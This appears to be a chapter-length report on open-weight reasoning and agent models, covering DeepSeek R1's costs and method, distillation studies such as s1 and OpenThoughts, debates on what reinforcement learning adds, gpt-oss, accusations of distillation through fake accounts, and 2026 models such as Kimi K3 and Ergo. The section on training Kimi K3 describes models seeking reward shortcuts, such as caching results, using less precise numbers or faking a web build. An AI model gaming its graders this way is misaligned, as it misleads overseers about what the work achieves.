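The narrower figure for V3 is nonetheless believable. Epoch AI checked it against the model's size and the amount of training text and found no sign that DeepSeek had understated it. The chips achieved only about 23% of their theoretical speed, so the run was, if anything, expensive for its size. Before DeepSeek published its figures for R1, Epoch AI had guessed that the reasoning training cost about $1 million, assuming up to 65,536 attempts in each training step. DeepSeek used only 512, but the actual cost was still about a third of the guess, so the chips were probably much less efficient in reinforcement learning than Epoch AI had assumed.

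Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepted that V3 was cheap but denied that it was a breakthrough. Data Center Dynamics reported his estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year. V3 was also somewhat weaker than the best American models of the previous year, so he would have expected it to cost about an eighth as much as they did. Amodei was a competitor and was arguing for stricter controls on chip exports to China, but his point about falling costs is consistent with Alibaba's result in September 2024, when it came close to GPT-4o with a fifth of Meta's compute.

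Building a model like DeepSeek-V3 took several million dollars in chip time and a team that had already done the research. A developer with a comparable base model could add reasoning for a few hundred thousand dollars.

### A permissive licence and a published method

R1's MIT License carried none of the obligations that Meta attached to Llama. A company of any size and in any country could sell R1, or modify it and rename the result.

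DeepSeek's method mattered more to other developers than its licence. Meta had also described its training at length, but repeating Llama 3.1 405B required tens of millions of dollars for chips. DeepSeek's paper gave the reward rules, the formula and most of the settings for a much cheaper kind of training, which developers could apply to whatever base model they had. DeepSeek itself trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba this way, using nearly the same settings as for R1. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Nature in September 2025 that nearly all work that year on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way.

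The published method would have been less useful if R1 had secretly depended on OpenAI's outputs. In January 2025, the media reported that OpenAI researchers suspected this, and Patel and colleagues also thought that some of DeepSeek's data came from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but it did not publish its training data, so outsiders cannot check. OpenAI had hidden o1's raw chains of thought, which made them hard to copy in bulk, but DeepSeek could still have collected final answers and summaries. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not entirely rule out copying, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work showed that the method was probably good enough without copying.

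Google also caught up quickly. It released a closed reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1, and Patel and colleagues considered it about as good as R1 and cheaper to use. They thought both companies caught up quickly because the approach was new, so developers could still make large gains with little compute and without pretraining a new model for each attempt.

The method worked only where a program could check the answer quickly and reliably. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* contrasts mathematics and code, where answers can be checked this way, with training on subjective human preferences. DeepSeek expected to extend the method to tools and software engineering, where developers can write suitable tests, but considered extending it to writing and other work that no program can reliably grade to be an open problem.

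## Small reasoning models trained on the output of larger ones

R1's weights take up 671 GB at 8 bits per parameter, so few people could run the model even though anyone could download it. On the day it released R1, DeepSeek also released six smaller models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It made them by training open models from Alibaba and Meta on reasoning that R1 had generated. The smallest fits on a phone, and all six beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics.

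### Learning from worked solutions

To distil reasoning, a developer gathers problems with known answers and has a strong model, the teacher, write several full solutions to each. A program or another model discards the solutions with wrong answers. The developer then fine-tunes a smaller model, the student, to reproduce the remaining solutions, including their false starts and checks. Because the student learns only from the teacher's text, the developer doesn't need the teacher's weights, and the two models can have different designs.

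DeepSeek trained the smaller models on the roughly 800,000 examples it had collected for the third stage of R1's own training. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, about 395,000 were mathematics problems, 211,000 were programming tasks, and most of the rest were general requests. The average example was about 5,400 tokens long.

For a solution made up of the tokens t₁ to t_T, fine-tuning lowers this quantity:

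loss = −(1/T) × sum over k of log p(tₖ | question, t₁ … tₖ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token. A 6,000-token solution gives the student 6,000 small corrections, one per token. In R1's reinforcement learning, a whole attempt receives a single reward, and the model learns nothing from a question if all 16 attempts fail. Fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions can teach the student even from problems it has never solved.

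Fine-tuning on a larger model's output is also much cheaper than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, and each student went through them two or three times. For a student with 32 billion parameters, the formula for training compute gives 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. At the speed Meta got from its H100s, that is about 1,100 to 1,700 chip-hours, or less than $3,500 at $2 an hour. R1-Zero, which has a similar number of active parameters, took 101,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning. The comparison is rough, because R1-Zero's much larger total size made it slower to run. But much of the difference comes from the method, because reinforcement learning requires the model to write millions of attempts one token at a time, whereas fine-tuning processes all the tokens of a finished solution together. The fine-tuning estimate also leaves out the cost of the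 teacher, which DeepSeek had already paid.

The Berkeley study of Alpaca-style models found that they picked up ChatGPT's style but little of its ability, except in narrow skills. Reasoning on problems with checkable answers is probably closer to those narrow skills, and the training examples include the reasoning steps as well as the answers.

### The R1-distilled models

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating | Weights at 4 bits |
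|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% | 954 | 0.75 GB |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 1,189 | 3.5 GB |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% | 1,205 | 4 GB |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% | 1,481 | 7 GB |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% | 1,691 | 16 GB |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% | 1,633 | 35 GB |
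| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% | 759 | closed |
| R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% | 2,029 | 336 GB |

The 32-billion-parameter model fits on one large gaming graphics card and came within about 7 points of R1 on AIME. The smallest model beat GPT-4o on AIME but scored far below it on GPQA and LiveCodeBench. It and the 7-billion-parameter model were built on Qwen models that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model was hardly better than a Qwen model less than half its size, so the choice of base model mattered as well as size.

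DeepSeek also tested whether a model of this size could learn as much without a teacher. It applied R1-Zero's reinforcement learning to Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME, 55.0% on GPQA Diamond and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench. The distilled version of the same base model scored 26, 7 and 17 points higher, with no reinforcement learning of its own. DeepSeek concluded that small models need less compute to learn from a teacher, but that going beyond the best existing models probably requires stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

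Reinforcement learning may still work well at this size, despite the result of DeepSeek's experiment. Alibaba fine-tuned QwQ-32B, released in March 2025, before applying reinforcement learning, and reported a score of 79.5% on AIME 2024, about the same as R1's. DeepSeek had skipped the initial fine-tuning. It got mixed results with smaller models. In early runs, a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts did not meaningfully improve on AIME, and they began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. But a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics rose to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own tuned version.

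### s1 and its thousand examples

Eleven days after R1's release, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *s1* that 1,000 examples could be enough to train a reasoning model. They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, including old AIME exams and the probability section of Stanford's doctoral qualifying exams in statistics, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a solution to each. They removed badly formatted examples and nearly all the questions that either of two Qwen models could already answer. They drew the 1,000 examples from the rest, covering 50 fields and favouring long solutions. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 chip-hours.

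They also controlled how long the finished model reasoned, using a technique they call budget forcing. To cut the reasoning short, their program inserts the marker that ends it, which forces the model to answer. To lengthen the reasoning, the program blocks that marker and adds the word "Wait", which often leads the model to check its work. In one example, the model first counted two r's in "raspberry", then corrected this to three after the program added "Wait".

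| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | – | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1-32B, stopping by itself | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1-32B, with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| o1-preview | not disclosed | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |

Most of the gain came from the fine-tuning. Budget forcing added 6.7 points on AIME, which is only two of the exam's 30 problems. The benefit levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the end marker too often sent the model into loops. s1 beat o1-preview at mathematics but was 14 points behind it on science questions.

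The examples did not all have to be correct. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct, and Muennighoff and colleagues kept the rest because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning. Careful selection mattered more. Training on 1,000 randomly chosen examples gave much worse results, and training on all 59,000 was hardly better than training on the selected 1,000. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the later s1.1 models learned from R1's solutions instead of Gemini's.

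*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the s1 result as evidence that pretrained weights already contain the ability to reason. This is plausible for s1's level of performance, since a thousand examples could hardly teach a model mathematics. But DeepSeek's model of the same size scored 16 points higher on AIME after training on 800 times as many examples, so larger datasets can still improve performance.

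### OpenThoughts

DeepSeek did not publish its 800,000 examples. OpenThoughts, a project led by researchers at Stanford, the University of Washington and several other institutions, set out to build public datasets that worked at least as well. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out which choices in building a dataset mattered. In each, they changed one step, produced 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them and tested the resulting model on eight benchmarks.

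Some of the findings went against common practice. Questions from the best one or two sources worked better than a mixture from eight or sixteen. Having the teacher answer each question many times was a good way to enlarge the dataset. None of the methods for filtering out wrong answers helped significantly, which agrees with the s1 results. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, although R1 scored higher on the tests.

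The final dataset has 1.2 million examples, with QwQ-32B as the teacher. The resulting model, OpenThinker3-7B, scored 69.0% on AIME 2024. It averaged 55.3% over twelve tests, compared with 42.9% for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. Two other groups had trained DeepSeek's model further with reinforcement learning, and their models averaged 52.9% and 51.6%. Better examples therefore helped slightly more than adding reinforcement learning to a model trained on the older examples, though a developer could use both.

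One of the advertised gains is doubtful. Guha and colleagues report an improvement of 20.5 points over DeepSeek's model on GPQA Diamond, but they measured that model at 33.2%, while DeepSeek had reported 49.1%. Against DeepSeek's figure, the gain is less than 5 points. OpenThoughts is open only from fine-tuning onward, because Alibaba has not released the text it pretrained Qwen on.

### How far the skill carries over

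Guha and colleagues held back four tests until they had finished their experiments, to see how well the training generalised. The distilled skill carried over to new problems of familiar kinds. On two newer mathematics contests, OpenThinker3-7B scored 53.3% and 42.7%, against 8.0% and 2.0% for the model it started from, and on newer programming problems the score rose from 16.3% to 51.7%. The skill did not carry over to the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, where the score fell slightly, from 12.7% to 10.2%, because its specialist questions depend on knowledge a small model lacks.

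The gains from budget forcing also transfer poorly between languages. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested budget forcing and two other ways of using more compute to answer a question, using small Qwen-based models and competition mathematics in 55 languages. Budget forcing raised a small reasoning model's score on the English AIME by 20 points, but the average gain in the other languages was only about 2 points. Someone who chooses a small model by its English mathematics scores could badly overestimate how well it will work in Swahili or Korean.

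### What reinforcement learning adds

If 1,000 examples can turn an ordinary model into a good reasoner, perhaps reinforcement learning also mostly brings out abilities that the base model already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p, it is:

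pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model might solve each of two problems 5% of the time and, after training, solve one 90% of the time and the other never. Its average score on a single attempt would rise from 5% to 45%. With 128 attempts at each problem, however, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would still solve only one.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but their base models caught up and passed them after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version did at 128 attempts. The trained models' solutions also already had a fairly high probability under the base models. Yue and colleagues concluded that the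 training made good solutions more frequent but did not create new ones, and sometimes lost old ones. With distillation, however, a student could learn new patterns from its teacher and solve problems that its base model could not.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers, since a base model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right number through bad reasoning. They counted an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning were right, as judged by a small model distilled from R1. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its base model up to 1,024 attempts.

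They also showed why a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Let c be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. Under GRPO, the method used for R1, the average advantages are:

sound reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β)/σ

flawed reasoning: −c(α − β)/σ

σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With c = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, sound reasoning has an average advantage of about +1.0 and flawed reasoning about −0.4, so training makes the sound kind more common. But the argument applies to reasoning that the model already produces some of the time. It does not explain how a model could learn something it never tries.

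Two facts also weaken the objection about luck. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems it solved, and found at least one with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems. In programming, it is nearly impossible to pass all the tests by guessing.

Several studies from 2026 support the view that base models already have much of the reasoning ability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved each of them within 64 attempts. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that setting just the first two tokens of a base model's answer could bring the model's performance close to that of its trained counterpart.

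Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, repeated that kind of test on 120 harder problems from four years of AIME exams. Reinforcement learning had raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 10.0% to 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered only 35% of this gain. They then let the base model write, but substituted the trained model's first-choice token wherever it differed from the base model's, which was at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. The trained model's advantage therefore came from a few token choices that the base model could not make by itself and that simple rules, such as inserting "Wait", did not reproduce.

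The clearest evidence for new abilities comes from artificial tasks. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on strings of symbols, using simple rules that replace a group of symbols with one. The model had to reduce long strings to a single symbol within 256 tokens. The harder strings needed more steps than would fit unless the model merged several steps into one, which it had never seen in pretraining. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts by using valid merged steps it had discovered during that training. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts instead brought faster improvement at first but then stalled, because the model also copied invalid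 steps that happened to appear in those attempts. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a model failed every problem of one type in 128 attempts and solved them all after reinforcement learning in stages.

Reinforcement learning can therefore build new procedures out of simpler ones, at least in long training on tasks designed to require it. In the mathematics experiments, it mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Most users still benefit from that, because they want the right answer the first time and often can't tell which of a hundred attempts is correct. The result also means that a strong open base model gives other developers much of what they need to build a reasoning model.

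### gpt-oss, for one GPU or a laptop

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It trained them with reinforcement learning and large-scale distillation from its own models. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The larger has 117 billion parameters, with 5.1 billion active per token, and the smaller has 21 billion, with 3.6 billion active. OpenAI stored most of the weights in about 4 bits each, so the larger model runs on a single chip with 80 GB of memory and the smaller on a machine with 16 GB. A laptop that reads 100 GB from memory per second could produce at most about 50 tokens a second with the smaller model, four times the limit for LLaMA-13B.

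OpenAI's own tests compared them with o4-mini, a small closed reasoning model it had released in April:

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, with tools | 97.9% | 98.7% | 99.5% |
| GPQA Diamond, without tools | 80.1% | 71.5% | 81.4% |
| Codeforces rating, with tools | 2,622 | 2,516 | 2,719 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 62.4% | 60.7% | 68.1% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 16.8% | 6.7% | 23.4% |

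The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, matched R1's January score on GPQA Diamond with a file of about 14 GB. On SimpleQA, however, R1 had scored 30.1%, while gpt-oss-20b gave wrong answers to most questions rather than declining to answer. Small models can learn to reason well, but they have less room for facts. A search tool can supply some of the missing facts.

OpenAI chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which has none of the user limits or naming rules in Meta's licences. OpenAI also let users see the complete chain of thought, which it had hidden in o1. It did not release the base models, the training data or the training code, and the models handle only text. OpenAI reported that the larger one took 2.1 million H100-hours to train, which would cost about $4 million at $2 an hour. A small laboratory could run or adapt such a model but would struggle to train one.

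By late 2026 users could choose from newer models of this size, such as Meta's Muse Glimmer, which needs about 15 GB at 4 bits. But in Mozilla's ranking, even the best open model that fits on a single graphics processor was far below the top score.

### Copying closed models without permission

DeepSeek allows others to train models on R1's answers, and Alibaba allows the same with QwQ-32B's. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models, and both have accused Chinese developers of doing this. OpenAI's suspicions about DeepSeek became public in January 2025, and OpenAI repeated the accusation in a memo to a US House committee in February 2026.

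Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Rowe (2026), in *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*.

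In July, US government officials made a similar claim, accusing Moonshot of using distillation to build Kimi K3. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) saw no evidence for this, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations. In a joint advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency and other agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies. At the end of the month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

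The companies' figures come from their own records, which outsiders cannot check. They suggest heavy use under false names but do not prove that the answers were used to train a particular model. If the accused did train on them, the quantities were large enough to matter, since DeepSeek's distilled models and OpenThinker3 needed only about a million examples each. DeepSeek's alleged total of 150,000 exchanges is much smaller, though s1 suggests that even a small, well-chosen set can help with a narrow skill.

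DeepSeek denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese newspaper Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to hold back China's progress and said distillation was common across the industry. It is common, but Anthropic's complaint is about fake accounts and broken terms of use, not the technique itself.

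EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures, which by October covered seven Chinese laboratories, measure how much distillation has helped Chinese developers catch up. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, thinks constant distillation from the strongest closed models probably explains much of how open developers keep up. Lambert builds open models himself at Ai2, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate distillation's role. But he expects distillation to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts.

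The results of open distillation support the same conclusion. R1's students all scored below R1 on the main tests, and s1 came close to its Gemini teacher on AIME without passing it. Copying can therefore help developers reach an existing ability sooner, but they need other methods as well to overtake the closed models. Since R1 and QwQ-32B, developers have also had capable teachers that they can use lawfully, so the closed models are probably most valuable to copy for skills that open models still lack.

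## Coding and agent models in 2026: Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and Amazon Ergo

R1 could not use tools and had little training in practical software work. By late 2025 closed models were doing such work for long stretches without help. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and reported a score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software. R1 had scored 49.2%. Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) lists Opus 4.5 among the models that had advanced tool use. Over the next year, Moonshot, Zhipu and Amazon released open models for the same kind of work.

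### From answers to tasks

An agent is a model running in a loop. A program called a harness gives the model a list of tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a web search. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Moonshot's Kimi Code are harnesses for software work.

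Small error rates matter more in long tasks. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and never repairs a mistake, it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. It finishes 37% of 100-step tasks at 99% per step, and 90% at 99.9%. Real agents notice and undo some of their mistakes, so the formula underestimates their success rate, but it shows why a slightly more reliable model can be far more useful. Long tasks also give the model more to read, because every file the agent opens and every command it runs adds text. A day's programming can fill hundreds of thousands of tokens.

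### From Kimi K2.6 to Ergo

Moonshot had started this kind of training early. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a mixture of experts with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot then generated many artificial examples of tool use and applied reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments. K2.5 could also process images and split a task into parts for several agents to work on at once. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, still had 1 trillion parameters with 32 billion active, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.6* catalogue page.

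Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, has nearly three times as many parameters. Moonshot AI compared it with the strongest closed models of the time and with GLM-5.2, the best earlier open model:

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software tasks) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 | 46.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 84.6 | 82.7 |
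| SWE-Marathon (long software tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 40.0 | 13.0 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (office work, rating) | 1,686 | 1,747 | 1,736 | 1,593 | 1,510 |
| AA-Briefcase (office work, rating) | 1,548 | 1,583 | 1,495 | 1,354 | 1,260 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 | – |

Different models ran in different harnesses, so gaps of a few points mean little. K3's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, was 85 rather than 88.3 in the comparison that later included Meta's Muse Spark Open. On SWE-Marathon, Anthropic's safeguards redirected 35% of Fable 5's tasks to a weaker model, which probably lowered Fable 5's score. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* concedes that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports a similar result from the independent firm Artificial Analysis, which gave K3 57.1 on its Intelligence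 Index, against 59.9 for Fable 5, 58.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51.1 for GLM-5.2.

Zhipu followed with GLM 5.3, which scored 69.5 on DeepSWE in tests Amazon published in December. That is 23 points more than Zhipu had reported for GLM-5.2. The two figures come from different testers, but in Amazon's tests Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored within about two points of their July results, so most of the gain is probably real.

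Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October with the same number of parameters as K3. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that Moonshot gave K3 much more reinforcement learning, covering hundreds of kinds of work, and reduced the computation some of its layers need for long texts. It also gives results from Agent Arena, which ranks models by how they perform as agents on users' own work. Agent Arena's operators estimate how far each model is above or below average, using signs such as failed commands and users confirming that a task is done, complaining, or correcting the agent. From more than 17,500 sessions, they put K3.1 Pro 5.1% above average and K3 0.9% above. The score for running commands reliably rose from −4.5% for K3 to +7.9% for K3.1 Pro. K3.1 Pro ranked first among open models but 13th overall.

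Moonshot also removed cybersecurity material from K3.1 Pro's later training before releasing the weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean PyTorch forum, says this lowered the model's score on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws from 90.5% to 81.0%, so the model kept much of the ability.

Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight language model, on 1 December. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active, and accepts up to a million tokens. It reads and writes only text, so it cannot process screenshots of the program it is writing. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) reports that Ergo scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 47 for K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis has evidently made the index harder since July, so these scores cannot be compared with K3's 57.1.

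### A larger base model

Moonshot argued in the K3 report that open developers had been neglecting pretraining. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* summarises the argument that these developers had quickly improved reinforcement learning and the use of extra computation after training, while most of their base models stayed near 1 trillion parameters. Moonshot expected that if they kept applying better methods to base models of the same size, their models would converge with one another and fall further behind the best closed ones. DeepSeek had taken a different course with V4 Pro, concentrating on processing long texts more efficiently. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but only 49 billion are active.

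Moonshot's approach brings back some of the heavy training compute of the Llama models. According to NVIDIA, Moonshot has not disclosed K3's pretraining datasets. If it used only as much text as for K2, the formula gives 6 × (1.04 × 10¹¹) × (1.55 × 10¹³) = 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. It may well have used more text. But Moonshot reports that changes in design, data and training let K3 reach the same prediction error as K2 with 40% of the training compute.

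### Memory for a million tokens

One of those changes reduces the memory and computation that long tasks need. An ordinary attention layer, the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on earlier ones, stores a key and a value for every token the model has read. The key works as a label for the information in the value. To process a new token, the layer compares that token's query with every stored key and combines the values whose keys match best. Both the memory and the work for each new token therefore grow with the length of the text.

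In 69 of K3's 93 attention layers, Moonshot replaced the growing store with tables of fixed size, a method it calls Kimi Delta Attention. Each layer has 96 tables, S, of 128 rows and 128 columns. When a token arrives with key k and value v, the layer makes two changes to each table and then reads from it with the query q:

S ← Diag(α) S

S ← S + β k (v − kᵀS)ᵀ

output = qᵀS

In the first line, α holds 128 numbers between 0 and 1, which fade each row at its own rate to make room for new information. In the second line, kᵀS is what the table currently returns for the new token's key, and β controls how far the layer replaces that with v. If β is 1 and k has length 1, reading the table with k immediately afterwards returns exactly v.

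A fixed table cannot hold every detail of a million tokens, so 24 of K3's 93 layers store a compressed entry for each token, using a method DeepSeek developed. These layers need 24 × 1,152 = 27,648 bytes per token at 16 bits per number, or 29 GB for a full window of 1,048,576 tokens. If all 93 layers worked this way, they would need 112 GB. The fixed tables add about 0.2 GB. K3 seems to lose little accuracy on long texts. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, it scored 91.2 when the harness condensed the text after 300,000 tokens and 90.4 when the text could grow to the full million.

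An agent also sends nearly the same text again at every step. In Moonshot's example, a coding request arrives with 400,000 tokens from earlier steps and 4,000 new ones. If the server still stores the results for the earlier tokens, it needs to process only the 4,000 new ones.

### Practising on millions of computers

Slow tests had limited DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on software work. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a walkthrough of Moonshot's report and code, explains how Moonshot overcame this limit. Each attempt runs on a small virtual computer, where the model can install programs, change settings and break things without affecting other attempts. Moonshot had tried containers, a lighter kind of isolation, but agents crashed the machines hosting the containers. Moonshot created 51.2 million virtual computers for training and evaluation.

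A virtual computer can spend up to 98% of its life waiting for the model to write the next step. Moonshot's software therefore saves the computer's state in 133 milliseconds, frees its memory and processor, and restores it in 49 milliseconds when the model is ready. Attempts vary widely in length, so once a set share has finished, the training program pauses the rest, updates the model and resumes them in the next round. This prevents a few very long attempts from holding up hundreds of chips. To grade an attempt, the program copies the virtual computer and runs the checks on the copy.

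Moonshot designed the rewards on the assumption that the model will look for shortcuts. On tasks that involve speeding up code for graphics chips, the grader measures correctness and speed but penalises tricks such as saving earlier results or using less precise numbers. A web project earns nothing if it fails to build or if the model fakes the result. Moonshot also varies the harness between groups of tasks, imitating Claude Code and Codex as well as its own Kimi Code, so that the model does not depend on one set of tools.

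Moonshot trained nine models in this way, one for each combination of three fields (general, agent and coding work) and three levels of effort. A model trained for low effort had a smaller allowance of tokens, and lost a point of reward for exceeding it. Moonshot then distilled the nine into one. When DeepSeek made R1's smaller versions, the students imitated text that R1 had written. K3's final model instead wrote its own attempts, and the teacher for that field and effort level scored each token:

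reward for a token = clip(log(p_teacher / p_student))

The reward is log 2, or about 0.69, if the teacher assigns the token twice the probability the student does, and about −0.69 if it assigns half. The "clip" function again limits extreme values. As in ordinary distillation, the student gets a correction for every token, but the corrections address mistakes the student itself makes.

Other developers can copy much of this. Moonshot published its method and the code for the virtual computers, for the new attention layers and for spreading experts across chips. It did not publish its reinforcement learning code, and the attention code supports running the model but not training it. Repeating R1's method required a base model and problems with known answers. Repeating K3's also requires a large collection of realistic tasks that are expensive to build, each with a working computer and a grader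 that is hard to cheat.

### The machines K3 and Ergo need

K3's weights are a 1.56-terabyte download. Ergo's 4-bit version is 626 GB, according to TrustList's *Ergo*, and the 16-bit version is 2.22 terabytes. A standard server with eight H100 chips has 640 GB of GPU memory, so K3 needs three servers. The 4-bit version of Ergo would fit on one, but that would leave only 14 GB for the text it is processing, so in practice it needs two.

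The costs below assume that renting a chip costs $2 an hour, as in the earlier training estimates, and that buying an eight-chip server costs $300,000, roughly its price when new.

| | LLaMA-13B | Ergo | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 13 billion | 1.1 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Active parameters | 13 billion | 55 billion | 104 billion |
| Compute per generated token | 26 billion FLOP | 110 billion FLOP | 208 billion FLOP |
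| Weights at about 4 bits | 8 GB | 626 GB | 1,560 GB |
| Machines | a good laptop | two servers (16 H100s) | three servers (24 H100s) |
| Rent per hour | – | $32 | $48 |
| Rent per month, running all the time | – | $23,000 | $35,000 |
| Purchase | $1,000–2,000 | $600,000 | $900,000 |

Newer chips have more memory. Eight H200s hold 1.1 terabytes, enough for Ergo, and eight B300s hold 2.3 terabytes, enough for Moonshot AI's K3. The copy of K3's model card that Dell hosts lists the model as compatible with a single server of eight B300s. Each of these newer servers costs more, so using fewer does not reduce the bill in proportion.

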